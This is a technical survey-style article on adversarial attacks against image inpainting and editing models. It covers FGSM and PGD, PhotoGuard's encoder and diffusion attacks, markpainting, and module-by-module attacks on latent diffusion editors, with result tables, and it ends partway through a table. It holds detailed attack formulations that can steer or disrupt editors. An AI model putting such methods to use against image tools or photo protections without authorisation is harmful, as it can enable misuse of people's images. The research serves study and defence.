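# Adversarial robustness of image inpainting and editing models

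## What is a conditional image-editing model, and what counts as an attack on it?

Image inpainting fills in a missing or masked part of a picture so that it fits the rest. Instruction-based editing changes a whole picture according to a written request, such as "make it snow". Both use conditional generative models, which are neural networks that generate an output from a given input. Here the input is a photo together with a mask, a class label or text. People use these models to remove passers-by from holiday pictures and retouch product photos, and also to put real people into scenes that never happened.

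Like other neural networks, these models are sensitive to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input computed to make the output go wrong. Researchers first studied the effect in classifiers, networks that assign a label to a picture. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed how to compute such a change in a single step. *Disrupting Deepfakes* (Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff, 2020) applied the idea to networks that alter faces, and *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) applied it to text-guided diffusion models. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model's output withstands these perturbations. It is harder to define for an edited picture than for a label, and the definition depends on how the photo enters the model.

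### From input image to output image

The simplest design is a feed-forward network, which computes its output in one pass. *Resolution-robust Large Mask Inpainting with Fourier Convolutions* (Suvorov, Logacheva and colleagues, 2021) introduced LaMa, an inpainting network of this kind. Its input has four channels, three for the red, green and blue values of the photo with the hole blanked out and one for the mask, which marks the hole. Its output is a complete colour picture. Suvorov and colleagues trained it to fill large random holes that they cut into real photographs. Some of its layers operate on the Fourier transform of the image, so a patch of the filling can depend on pixels anywhere in the photo, not only those near the edge of the hole. The trained network uses no randomness, so the same photo and mask always give the same filling.

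A latent diffusion model takes a longer route, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) set out in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An encoder, usually half of a variational autoencoder (VAE), compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent code. Training adds a random amount of noise n to that code. A second network, the denoiser, then has to predict the noise from the noisy code z_t, the noise level t and the condition c, and its weights change so as to reduce the average of

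‖ n − n̂(z_t, t, c) ‖²

where n̂ is the prediction. To generate a picture, the model starts from noise and applies the denoiser many times over, removing a little of the noise at each step. The decoder, the VAE's other half, turns the finished code back into pixels. Text enters through cross-attention, layers in which each position of the image code takes in a weighted mixture of the words in the prompt.

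A photo can enter this process at several points. In the most direct method, described by Salman and colleagues, the model adds noise to the photo's code and denoises the result under the new prompt. Diffusion inpainters instead have a dedicated input for the photo. Their denoiser receives the mask and the masked photo alongside the noisy code, as Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024) explain in *DiffusionGuard*. Pixels inside the hole never reach the network, so any perturbation added to them doesn't either.

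InstructPix2Pix (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022) is an instruction-based editor built on Stable Diffusion, an openly released latent diffusion model, and needs no mask. It stacks the code of the entire source photo onto the noisy code through extra input channels, and uses the written instruction in place of a caption. At each step the denoiser runs without any condition, with the photo alone, and with both photo and instruction, and the sampler amplifies the differences between these predictions. The user sets two scales, s_I for how closely the result follows the photo and s_T for how closely it follows the instruction. A perturbation is part of the photo, so s_I presumably also affects how strongly it acts.

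Many newer editors replace Stable Diffusion's convolutional denoiser, a U-Net, with a transformer, the architecture of large language models. One openly available example is Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 Kontext, which Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025) describe in *FLUX.1 Kontext*. Its encoder shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of eight, and the model then packs the result into tokens, the units a transformer processes. In *Copying As Defense*, Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026) count 1,024 tokens for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, so each token represents 16 by 16 pixels. Kontext appends the source photo's tokens to those of the picture being generated, gives the two sets different position labels, and processes both together with the instruction's tokens.

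Attention links the groups. In every attention layer, each token of the new picture divides a total weight of one among all the tokens of the text, the new picture and the source photo, so more weight on the source photo leaves less for the instruction. Kontext's training target differs a little from the one above, in that the network predicts the direction of a straight line between picture and noise, but generation still runs from noise to picture.

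Batifol and colleagues write image editing as sampling from p(x | y, c), the distribution of output images x given a source photo y and an instruction c. The notation also fits diffusion inpainters if c includes the mask. The attacks considered here change y but not c or the model's weights.

### The perturbation and its budget

Let x now stand for the photo that goes into the model and δ for the perturbation, so that the model receives x + δ. The perturbation budget ε caps the change in any single pixel value:

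‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The symbol on the left, the maximum norm, is the largest change to any color value in the picture. Digital images usually store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1, so a budget of ε = 8/255 means each value can change by up to eight of the original levels in either direction. A red value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A change of eight levels is hard to notice on a textured surface and somewhat easier to notice in a clear sky.

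Budgets are only comparable when they use the same pixel scale. Many networks use pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as 0 to 1, so a budget of 16/255 is eight levels on the wider scale and sixteen on the narrower one. *DiE-VL* (2026), on protecting photos from editors, avoids the ambiguity by giving 16/255 together with the range from 0 to 1. In other papers, the reader has to infer the scale. Ruiz and colleagues use ε = 0.05 and report average per-pixel differences above 1 between some outputs, which cannot happen on a scale from 0 to 1. If their scale runs from −1 to 1, as is common for such networks, 0.05 is about six levels.

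Goodfellow and colleagues give a simple explanation of why so small a change can matter. Take a single unit that multiplies n inputs by weights and adds up the results. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The sum therefore grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, so with ε = 8/255 the sum can shift by some 24,700 times m. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out, and with weights of similar size it typically shifts the sum by only about 28 times m. Real editors are not linear, so these figures illustrate the effect but don't predict its size. They do show why random noise of equal strength is a sensible control, which Salman and colleagues use.

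### Computing the perturbation

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues applies this reasoning to a whole network. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss of a classifier with weights θ on a picture x with correct label y. The gradient of L with respect to x gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a slight change raises the loss. FGSM discards the size of the gradient, keeps its sign, and moves every value by the full budget at once:

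x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

One step is crude, since the gradient changes as soon as the picture does. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes many smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

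The projection Π resets any pixel value that differs from the original photo by more than ε to the edge of the budget. *SPIN* (2026), a method for protecting photos, uses a budget of 8/255 and 20 PGD steps of 1/255, and also clips the picture to the valid pixel range after each update. Salman and colleagues use a budget of 16/255 and 200 steps of 2/255. With either setting, a pixel value can reach the edge of the budget in eight steps. The remaining steps revise the earlier changes, because a value that was first raised may do more harm if it is lowered once the others have changed.

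Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD finds the worst perturbation by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better. They tested only small classifiers for handwritten digits and thumbnail photos. A diffusion editor has a random start and many denoising steps between the input photo and the output, so a failed PGD attack on it is weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack on one of those classifiers.

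An editor has no correct label, so the attacker needs another loss. Ruiz and colleagues write G for the model, choose a reference picture r, and measure the distance d between r and the output:

maximise d(G(x + δ), r) with r = G(x), or minimise d(G(x + δ), r) with r = a chosen target

The version on the left pushes the output away from what the model would produce from the untouched photo, while the version on the right pulls it towards a specific target, such as a plain grey picture. An attack using the left version has to start from a random perturbation, because at δ = 0 the outputs for the perturbed and untouched photos are identical and the gradient of their squared distance is zero.

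### The owner as attacker

In the classifier literature, the attacker is a malicious person who wants, for example, a stop sign to be misclassified. In work on image editors, the attacker is often someone trying to protect a photo from misuse. Salman and colleagues describe a person who perturbs a photo before posting it, so that a stranger who later feeds it to an editor gets an unrealistic result. They call this immunization. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of such methods, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the photo's owner the "protector" and the person who runs the editor the "adversary", and note that this reverses the classical usage. Choi and colleagues use the terms "defender" and "malicious user".

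Computing δ is mathematically an attack on the model, whether it is called an attack or a protection. A large effect exposes a weakness in the editor and also protects the photo, so a defence that hardens the editor weakens that protection. In *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) test their hardened encoder against PhotoGuard, the immunization method of Salman and colleagues. Success on that test means that the editor is more dependable but that PhotoGuard protects photos less well against it.

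Attacking a classifier and protecting an image from editing differ more in timing than in motive. Someone attacking a classifier can usually observe the defence and try again. An image's owner commits to one perturbation when posting it, and someone editing the image can then choose the mask, prompt and model, or compress and clean the image first.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute exact gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and look at the outputs. Researchers use "gray-box" for different cases in between. Ruiz and colleagues use it when the attacker knows the model fully but doesn't know about any processing, such as blurring, applied to the input beforehand. Zhang and colleagues use it when the attacker's model and the target share components.

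Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, point out that most methods for protecting photos need white-box access, while leading commercial editors such as GPT-Image, Gemini and Grok Imagine can be used only through an interface. Estimating gradients from queries alone is possible but takes thousands of queries. Each edit takes 15 to 30 seconds, and Nasery and colleagues estimate that protecting a single photo this way would cost more than 50 dollars.

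The usual way around this is transfer, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on an available model, the surrogate, and hopes that it also works on the target. White-box results are useful to developers because they show the worst case. Black-box tests are more informative for image owners, who seldom know which editor a stranger will use, as Zhang and colleagues observe.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and recomputes the attack against the defended model. Suppose a service blurs every photo before editing it. Perturbations made for the original model may stop working, but an attacker who knows about the blur can include it in the gradient computation and look for a perturbation that survives it. Old perturbations alone are therefore an easy test of a defence. When the attacker is the photo's owner, the person who wants the edit can also adapt. If they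 suspect a perturbation, they can run the photo through a program built to remove it.

### Adversarial training

The best-known defence is to train on perturbed inputs. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation with the highest loss for each example. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed examples. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and the perturbations must be recomputed each time the weights change. Ten PGD steps per example add roughly ten forward and backward passes, which is a lot of compute for a model with billions of weights.

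Lee and colleagues adapt the scheme to the encoder of a latent diffusion model. In the inner step, they search for the δ that makes the VAE's reconstruction of x + δ differ most from the clean photo x. In the outer step, they adjust the encoder to shrink that difference. They also add a term that keeps the codes of clean photos close to those of the original encoder, because the denoiser, which they leave unchanged, was trained only on codes of that kind.

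Adversarial training has nothing to do with the contest inside a generative adversarial network (GAN), although the literature uses the word "adversarial" for both. A GAN consists of a generator G and a discriminator D, a classifier that learns to tell real pictures from generated ones while the generator learns to fool it. Ruiz and colleagues set the two ideas side by side. For a generator that edits a photo x towards a class c, the ordinary GAN loss is

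E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x, c)))]

and the simplest version with adversarial training replaces G(x, c) by G(x + δ, c), where δ is the result of an attack. Without that δ, no amount of competition between generator and discriminator prepares the model for a perturbed photo. LaMa's training includes an "adversarial loss", and so does the training of FLUX.1's autoencoder. Both are discriminators and imply nothing about robustness.

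### What a robust editor would be

A classifier is robust at a given photo if its label stays correct for every perturbation within the budget. This definition assumes that the photo has one right answer and that the answer stays the same under all of those perturbations. Neither assumption holds for image editing.

Inpainting is "inherently ambiguous", as Suvorov and colleagues put it, because a wide hole has many plausible fillings besides the original content. Diffusion models also produce a different picture for each random seed, so two edits of the same untouched photo can differ. Experimenters therefore hold the seed fixed. *SPIN* uses the same instruction, seed and sampling settings for the clean and the protected photo, so any difference in the output must come from the perturbation. Salman and colleagues first searched for a seed that gave a realistic edit of the clean photo and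 then reused it on the protected one, so their comparison concerns edits that would have succeeded without the perturbation.

The other difficulty is that an editor must depend on its input. A classifier can, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, be constant around each training example and lose nothing by it. An editor that was constant in this way would erase freckles, fabric and small print, whose contrast may be no greater than that of a perturbation. A model that ignored the photo altogether would be perfectly robust and useless. What one can ask for is that a small change in the photo leads only to a small change in the result. With f for the editor, s for the seed and d for a distance between pictures, the requirement reads

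d( f(x + δ, c, s), f(x, c, s) ) ≤ τ for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Researchers have to choose both d and the tolerance τ. Ruiz and colleagues count an output as disrupted when its squared pixel distance from the clean output reaches 0.05, a level at which they found distortions very noticeable. Abdel Magid and colleagues check whether the requested change appears on the person in the photo, rather than how far the output has moved.

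### Measures of difference

Most experiments report several of the following numbers.

| Measure | What it compares | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | two images, by mean squared pixel difference, in decibels | higher means closer |
| SSIM (structural similarity) | two images, by local brightness, contrast and structure | 1 means identical |
| LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) | two images, by their features in a pretrained network | lower means closer |
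| FID (Fréchet inception distance) | two sets of images, by the statistics of their features | lower means closer |
| CLIP similarity | an image and a text, or two images, by the angle between their representations in CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures | higher means a better match |

The meaning of a PSNR value depends on which images are compared. A high PSNR between a photo and its perturbed copy means that the perturbation is hard to see, while a low PSNR between the edits of those two photos means that the perturbation had a large effect.

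If an attacker changes every value in a photo by the full 8/255, the PSNR between the changed photo and the original is about 30 decibels, the lowest the budget allows. Batifol and colleagues compressed and restored 4,096 ordinary pictures with various autoencoders, and measured a PSNR of 31.1 decibels for FLUX.1's autoencoder and 25.0 for Stable Diffusion's. Measured by PSNR, Stable Diffusion's autoencoder typically alters an untouched photo more than an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can.

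Pixel-based metrics work poorly for inpainting because they count a different but equally plausible fill as an error, so Suvorov and colleagues prefer LPIPS and FID. FID evaluates whole sets of images and becomes unreliable when the sets are small. For text-guided edits, Salman and colleagues compare the CLIP embeddings of the output and the prompt. Brooks and colleagues use a variant called directional similarity, which checks whether the change from the original image to the edited one matches the change between their captions.

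## How does a gradient attack change what an inpainting network paints?

Attacks on generative models began with autoencoders, which compress a picture into a code and rebuild it. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, wanted a slightly altered picture to come out as a completely different one. Minimising the distance between the output and the target picture gave them only blurrier reconstructions, so they attacked the code instead. They looked for the distortion δ that minimises

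Δ( z(x + δ), z(t) ) + C · ‖δ‖

where z is the encoder, t the target picture, Δ a distance between codes, and C a constant that sets the price of a visible distortion. This worked, but not cheaply. Over 25 pairs of pictures and 100 values of C, the output moved towards the target roughly in proportion to the distortion, and distortions big enough to fool a classifier left the reconstruction almost untouched. Classifiers turned out to have the same proportionality in their internal scores. Their last layer converts those scores into probabilities, and there a gradual drift becomes a sudden change of label. Autoencoders have no such layer.

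Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, had more success with the output. On photos of house numbers, their attack on the code turned about 85 of 100 pictures into convincing zeros, and their attack on the output about 5. The two did equally well on handwritten digits, and the output attack did slightly better on celebrity faces. The output attack took three to four times as long because every step had to run the decoder as well as the encoder.

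### Ruining the fill or choosing it

The two losses from the previous section carry over to inpainting once the mask is in the formula. Let M be 1 on visible pixels and 0 in the hole, and let ⊙ stand for multiplication pixel by pixel. The network f then paints f((x + δ) ⊙ M, M). An untargeted attack pushes this away from the clean fill:

maximise d( f((x + δ) ⊙ M, M), f(x ⊙ M, M) ) with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

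A targeted attack pulls it towards a picture t of the attacker's choice:

minimise d( f((x + δ) ⊙ M, M), t ) with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The untargeted loss is still used for text-guided editors, for example in *Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits* (2025). Both losses also have versions that compare codes rather than finished pictures, and *AdLift* (2025), which protects 3D scenes from editing, lists the two. Kos and colleagues had found that the untargeted version on codes usually failed, because the distance between codes can grow without limit and outweigh the penalty on distortion. A fixed budget ε removes that problem.

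The attack's target output can also be the input photo itself. If the attack succeeds, the editing model returns the photo unedited, which *A Survey of Defenses Against AI-Generated Visual Media* (2024) calls "nullifying disruption".

In *Watermark Vaccine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) tried both ruining and nullifying attacks on networks that find a visible watermark and paint over it. These networks closely resemble inpainters, but they work out the mask themselves. With a budget of 8/255 and 50 steps, the ruining attack on a network called WDNet lowered the PSNR between its output and the unmarked photo from 38.6 to 29.7 decibels. Random noise within the same budget lowered it only to 38.2. The damage was moderate. The output's root-mean-square error was about 8.5 levels out of 255, hardly more than the eight levels that the attacker could add to the input, and part of that error may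 be the perturbation passing through. WDNet still removed the watermark.

Liu and colleagues' nullifying attack perturbs the photo before it has a watermark to *reduce* the network's error on it, so that the network outputs an empty mask and returns the photo unchanged. The perturbation still has an effect after a watermark is added, and the network then tends to fail to detect the mark. Within the marked area, the difference between WDNet's output and the watermarked picture fell from 54 levels to 30. For another network, BVMR, the same attack reduced the difference only from 44 to 40.

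### Image translators at a fixed budget

Ruiz and colleagues tested the untargeted attack on four conditional GANs at ε = 0.05. They ran iterative FGSM, which is PGD without the random start, for 20 steps of size 0.01. They counted an output as disrupted using a threshold of 0.05 on its squared distance from the clean output.

| Network | Task | Disrupted after one step | Disrupted after 20 steps | Mean squared distance after 20 steps |
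|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | change hair colour, gender or age | 100% | 100% | 1.525 |
| pix2pixHD | turn a label map into a street scene | 96% | 100% | 1.110 |
| CycleGAN | turn a photo into a Monet | 22% | 100% | 0.802 |
| CycleGAN | turn zebras into horses | 21% | 100% | 0.242 |
| GANimation | change facial expression | 0% | 34.9% | 0.046 |

Although StarGAN and CycleGAN's horses both score 100%, the attack changed StarGAN's outputs about three times as much by average absolute pixel difference (1.134 against 0.385). GANimation's average is just under the threshold, so many of the outputs counted as intact were probably only slightly below it, and a larger budget does raise most of them above it.

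GANimation's design probably accounts for part of its resistance. It produces a colour picture and an attention map, which marks where the colour picture should replace the original photo. Everywhere else, the network copies the photo, including any perturbation, without amplifying it.

The same design may make it easy for an attacker to stop the network from editing. In another experiment, apparently also on GANimation, Ruiz and colleagues used the input photo as the attack's target output. Without an attack, the edit changed pixel values by 0.091 on average. With 80 attack steps computed for the right expression, the change shrank to about 0.0001, so the network returned almost the original photo. A network that resists attacks meant to ruin its output can therefore still fail completely at the same budget when the attacker has a different goal.

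### Which goal works better?

Ruiz and colleagues compared five attack goals on StarGAN. With the iterative attack, pushing the output away from the clean output gave a mean squared distance from the clean output of 1.574. Pushing it away from the input photo gave 1.444 and saves one run of the network. The targeted attacks gave much smaller distances, with 0.694 for a white target, 0.532 for random noise and 0.335 for black. With a single-step attack, all five goals gave similar distances.

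This ranking is less informative than it seems because it measures distance from the clean output, which is exactly what the winning attack maximises. An attack that turned every face black would be scored only on the distance between an ordinary face and a black square, however useless the result. The table doesn't show which attack is best at making a particular picture appear.

Ruiz and colleagues also adapted Kos and colleagues' attack on the code to each intermediate layer of StarGAN in turn. Attacking the best layer gave a squared distance of 0.817, against 1.365 for attacking the output. On the house numbers, the code had been by far the better place to attack, so the better target depends on the network.

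The ranking of attack goals also changes for latent diffusion models. In *Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization*, Zheng, Liang and Wu (2023) used a small budget of 4/255 and judged attacks by how far the edited picture departed from the source photo in CLIP similarity, which neither kind of attack optimises directly. For face photos, the similarity was 93.4 without an attack and 83.4 with the best of the earlier attacks, all of which they class as untargeted. It fell to 74.7 when they steered the denoiser's predictions towards one fixed, busy black-and-white pattern, and to 67.5 when they also pulled the photo's latent code towards that pattern. They argue that a targeted attack can use a pattern chosen because it looks bad, whereas an untargeted loss makes the photo improbable under the model, which need not make it look bad.

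The success of a targeted attack depends heavily on the choice of target, and earlier targeted attacks on diffusion models had performed worse than untargeted ones. The newer targeted attack's visible advantage is also smaller than the similarity scores suggest. In a survey, 1,304 artists judged its pictures to be worse in 55% of comparisons with the strongest earlier method. The survey covered customisation, which includes retraining a model on someone's pictures as well as editing a single photo.

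An attack's target can leave recognisable traces in the edited image. In *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026), a tiger target led to ear-like shapes, and a sunflower target led to circular patterns. An abstract mandala left no distinctive pattern, although the edits still differed greatly from the source photo.

### Markpainting

*Markpainting* (Khachaturov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) shows that an attacker can make inpainters fill a hole with a chosen picture. In its main example, the mask covers an empty canvas in a cartoon, and the inpainter fills the canvas with something close to the *Mona Lisa*. The attacker perturbs only the cartoon around the canvas.

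The loss has two parts:

L = L_VGG + 4 · (mean squared error)

The squared error compares the painted result with the target pixel by pixel. The perceptual loss, L_VGG, compares their features in VGG, a network trained to classify photos, and is meant to recover structure that people recognise. Khachaturov and colleagues chose the factor of 4 by experiment and found that larger factors brought the result closer to the target.

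The attack lowers this loss with steps like those of PGD, each by default a fiftieth of the budget, but sets the step to zero inside the hole. When it targets several inpainters, it computes a step for each and adds the steps together before changing the picture. Each step keeps only the signs of the gradients, so every inpainter has the same weight in the sum. If brightening a pixel would lower the loss for three of six models and darkening it would lower the loss for the other three, the pixel stays as it is for that round. Given one cartoon perturbed this way, all six inpainters tested painted a recognisable *Mona Lisa*.

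The method also protects watermarks. The owner uses the watermarked picture as the target, so that an inpainter used to remove the mark paints it back in. Khachaturov and colleagues show this on a Van Gogh seascape, but with a perturbation budget of 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that allows a clearly visible change of about 76 levels out of 255.

Among plain colours, green was the hardest to make the network paint and blue the easiest, and the choice of colour affected the attack's success more than the size of the hole did. Khachaturov and colleagues suspect that green was hard because their test photos, and perhaps the training data, contained little of it. Shapes that don't continue naturally from the edge of the hole were also difficult. Inpainters trained on faces readily painted a different face.

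### Does a wider view make an inpainter easier to steer?

Khachaturov and colleagues attribute the weakness to an inpainter's need to use the whole picture to fill a hole well. If the hole covers a squirrel's eye, for example, the pixels around it show only fur, so the inpainter has to infer the eye from the rest of the photo, which shows a squirrel in a particular pose. An attacker can therefore spread the perturbation over the whole picture too. As evidence, they show that the gradients of one inpainter, EdgeConnect, for such a photo are large both near the eye and far away from it.

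If this is the reason, inpainters that make better use of distant pixels should be easier to steer. Khachaturov and colleagues report that markpainting works better on more advanced models. They tested it on 16 photos from Places2, a collection of scenes. The holes covered 5, 10 or 20% of the picture, and the targets were plain red, green or blue. The percentages below, calculated from their averages, show how much closer the fill came to the target with a budget of 0.3.

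| Inpainter | Year | Training pictures | Fall in loss | Fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | 2018 | ImageNet | 38% | 35% |
| GMCNN | 2018 | faces | 26% | none (28% rise) |
| EdgeConnect | 2019 | Places2, Paris streets or faces | 79% | 70% |
| RFR | 2020 | Paris streets or faces | 67% | 62% |
| RN | 2020 | Places2 | 86% | 83% |
| CRFILL | 2020 | Places2 or salient objects | 80% | 95% |

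The four later models were much less resistant to attack than the two from 2018 on both measures, but the models differ in more than age. The test photos came from Places2, and the three least resistant models all have versions trained on Places2. GMCNN, the most resistant, was trained on faces but tested on scenes. Training conditions can change an inpainter's behaviour considerably even without an attack. In *The Impact of Hole Geometry on Relative Robustness of In-Painting Networks*, Mortazavi and Yan (2020) trained one network separately on four kinds of holes, and the version trained on upright rectangles did clearly worse on other shapes. Rotating the rectangles during training removed most of that weakness.

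Pixel scales may also explain part of the difference between models. The squared distance between the clean fills and the coloured targets is about 1.2 for Generative, GMCNN and CRFILL, and about 0.3 for the other three. Using pixel values from −1 to 1 in the first group and from 0 to 1 in the second would produce this factor of four. If so, the same nominal budget was only half as large, relative to the pixel range, for both of the 2018 models and for CRFILL. The attack still steered CRFILL, so scale can't explain the whole difference. On a common scale, the clean fills of all six models match the original photos about equally well, with a PSNR between 17 and 19 decibels. PSNR is a poor measure of fill quality, but on these 16 photos it doesn't suggest that the easily steered models were the better inpainters.

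Generative, the oldest model, poses a different problem for the explanation. Its contextual attention layer fills the hole using patches from elsewhere in the photo, so it does use distant pixels, yet it was still hard to steer. Perhaps a network that borrows existing patches has trouble painting a colour that the photo doesn't contain. If so, how easily an inpainter can be steered depends more on how it uses distant pixels than on whether it uses them.

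The squirrel argument gives a good reason why distant pixels can influence a fill, and the gradients show that they do in at least one network. But the comparison of six models doesn't establish that a wider view makes an inpainter vulnerable. A cleaner test would use a single inpainter, perturb first only a band around the hole and then only the pixels outside that band, and compare the fills.

### Varied fills from a deterministic network

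The same sensitivity can be useful. LaMa, the inpainter with Fourier layers described earlier, has only 27 million weights. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) chose it over diffusion models for its speed, because the paper's method needs about a thousand inpainted pictures to explain one decision by a classifier. But LaMa gives only one fill for each photo and mask, so a user who dislikes that fill has no other to choose from.

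In *Attack Deterministic Conditional Image Generative Models for Diverse and Controllable Generation*, Chu, Xing and colleagues (2024) attack an inpainting network to get different fills for the same photo. They add a little random noise to the masked photo, then take ten gradient steps that push the fill away from the default one, with the total change capped at 0.09. With random noise alone, LaMa paints much the same fill as before. The attack produces visibly different faces, with an average LPIPS of 0.061 between them. Quality drops only slightly, with FID rising from 50.4 to 53.0. The ten steps take about two seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for a normal fill.

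The variety comes from the starting noise, and very little is enough. Chu and colleagues started five attacks on the same masked photos from noise with a variance of 10⁻¹⁴, and the perturbations moved apart about 150 times as far as they did with Adam, a standard optimiser. This is probably because the update uses the gradient's sign. Where a gradient is close to zero, a tiny difference in the starting noise can flip its sign, and the pixel then takes a full step in the opposite direction.

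For a targeted version, they replace the target picture by a text. With I for CLIP's representation of a picture and T for that of a text, the attack maximises the cosine of the angle between

I(new fill) − I(default fill) and T(wanted description) − T(source description)

so a user can ask for an angry face without retraining LaMa, which never saw a caption.

Chu and colleagues link the variety of outputs to the task. An inpainter should have more freedom than a network that enlarges photos, because a large hole can be filled in many ways, whereas an enlarged photo has to match the small one. Their measurements are inconclusive. The outputs of a style-transfer network, which has to preserve the photo's layout, differed by an LPIPS of 0.32, about five times LaMa's value. But the attack on that network allowed perturbations nearly three times as large, and the whole picture could change instead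 of just the hole.

Chu and colleagues use essentially the same untargeted loss that wrecked StarGAN's faces, yet most of their results look plausible. An output can be far from the clean one whether it looks plausible or wrecked. When the attack on LaMa fails, the network tends to fill the hole with one of a few standard patterns from its training, which Chu and colleagues liken to the averaged-looking "eigenfaces" of early face recognition.

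## Which part of a latent diffusion editor is easiest to attack?

A latent diffusion editor passes the photo through an encoder, a denoiser and a decoder. An attacker can measure the loss at any point along this chain, and the choice affects how much compute the attack needs and what kind of damage it does. The experiments comparing these options date mostly from 2023 and 2024 and used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.1, which are now old models.

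### PhotoGuard's two attacks

Salman and colleagues gave PhotoGuard two versions. The encoder attack pulls the photo's code towards a target code z_target, for example the code of a plain grey picture. With E for the encoder, it solves

minimise ‖ E(x + δ) − z_target ‖² with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The denoiser then starts from something close to the code of a grey picture, with little of the photo left in it. The diffusion attack compares finished pictures instead. With f for the whole editor and x_target for a target picture, it solves

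minimise ‖ f(x + δ) − x_target ‖² with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

In one example, the photo shows two men watching a tennis match and the prompt describes two men at a wedding. After the encoder attack, the output has visible flaws, but the men still wear wedding suits because the prompt reaches the denoiser by a separate path that this attack doesn't affect. After the diffusion attack, the output also loses the suits.

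The diffusion attack needs far more computation and memory than the encoder attack. Nasery and colleagues write the editor as f(x) = g(E(x)), where E is the encoder and g is everything after it. The encoder attack needs only the gradient of E. The diffusion attack also needs the gradient of g, which contains the denoiser once for every denoising step, and computing that gradient normally means keeping every step's intermediate results in memory. Salman and colleagues generated their edits in 100 steps, but the full gradient didn't fit on a 40 GB graphics card, so their results for the diffusion attack use a gradient computed through only a few steps.

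One experiment compared 60 edits of perturbed photos with edits of the original photos, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Perturbation | FID | SSIM | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.6 | 0.75 | 19.2 |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 | 14.9 |
| Diffusion attack | 167.6 | 0.50 | 13.6 |

The encoder attack lowers PSNR by 4.3 decibels compared with random noise, and the diffusion attack lowers it by another 1.3. That further drop is modest, since PSNR varied by two to three decibels from picture to picture. FID shows a bigger gap between the attacks, but 60 pictures is a small sample for FID. Even random noise changes the details of an edit quite a lot, since its PSNR of 19.2 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 28 levels out of 255. Salman and colleagues nevertheless describe the edits after random noise as almost identical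 to normal ones.

An attack called AdvDM, which appeared the same year, involves the denoiser with less computation. It adds a random amount of noise to the photo's code, runs the denoiser once, and increases the denoiser's ordinary training loss, the squared error between the added noise n and the prediction n̂ from the noisy code z_t. In *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) timed 100 attack steps on 512 by 512 pixel images. AdvDM took about 65 seconds and 16 GB of memory, and the encoder attack took about 30 seconds and 8 GB. Another method, Mist, adds the losses from these two attacks together. *DCT-Shield* (2025) still sorts earlier protections into encoder attacks, diffusion attacks and combinations of the two.

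### Module by module

PhotoGuard's results compare two attacks, but they don't isolate the parts of the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*, tried to do that by attacking eight modules separately. For each module m, they looked for the perturbation that changes the module's output most:

maximise ‖ f^m(x + δ, p) − f^m(x, p) ‖ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.1

where f^m is the output of module m and p is the prompt. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this budget is about 25 levels. Each attack took 15 steps of size 0.01, and for modules inside the denoiser it targeted the output at every denoising step.

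They built their test set from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photos. They kept the photos that best matched their captions, had GPT-3.5 rewrite the captions as new scenes with the same objects, and asked a volunteer to rank the results. This gave 500 image-prompt pairs (100 photos with five prompts each) for "image variation" models, which redraw the whole picture. For inpainting models, they made 500 triplets of image, prompt and mask. The mask protects the main object, and the model repaints everything else.

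The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The CLIP score measures how well the output matches the prompt, and PSNR compares the output with the normal edit. Lower values of either mean more damage.

| Where the attack measures its loss | Variation: CLIP | Variation: PSNR | Inpainting: CLIP | Inpainting: PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.74 | – | 34.40 | – |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 34.18 | 15.5 | 34.31 | 16.0 |
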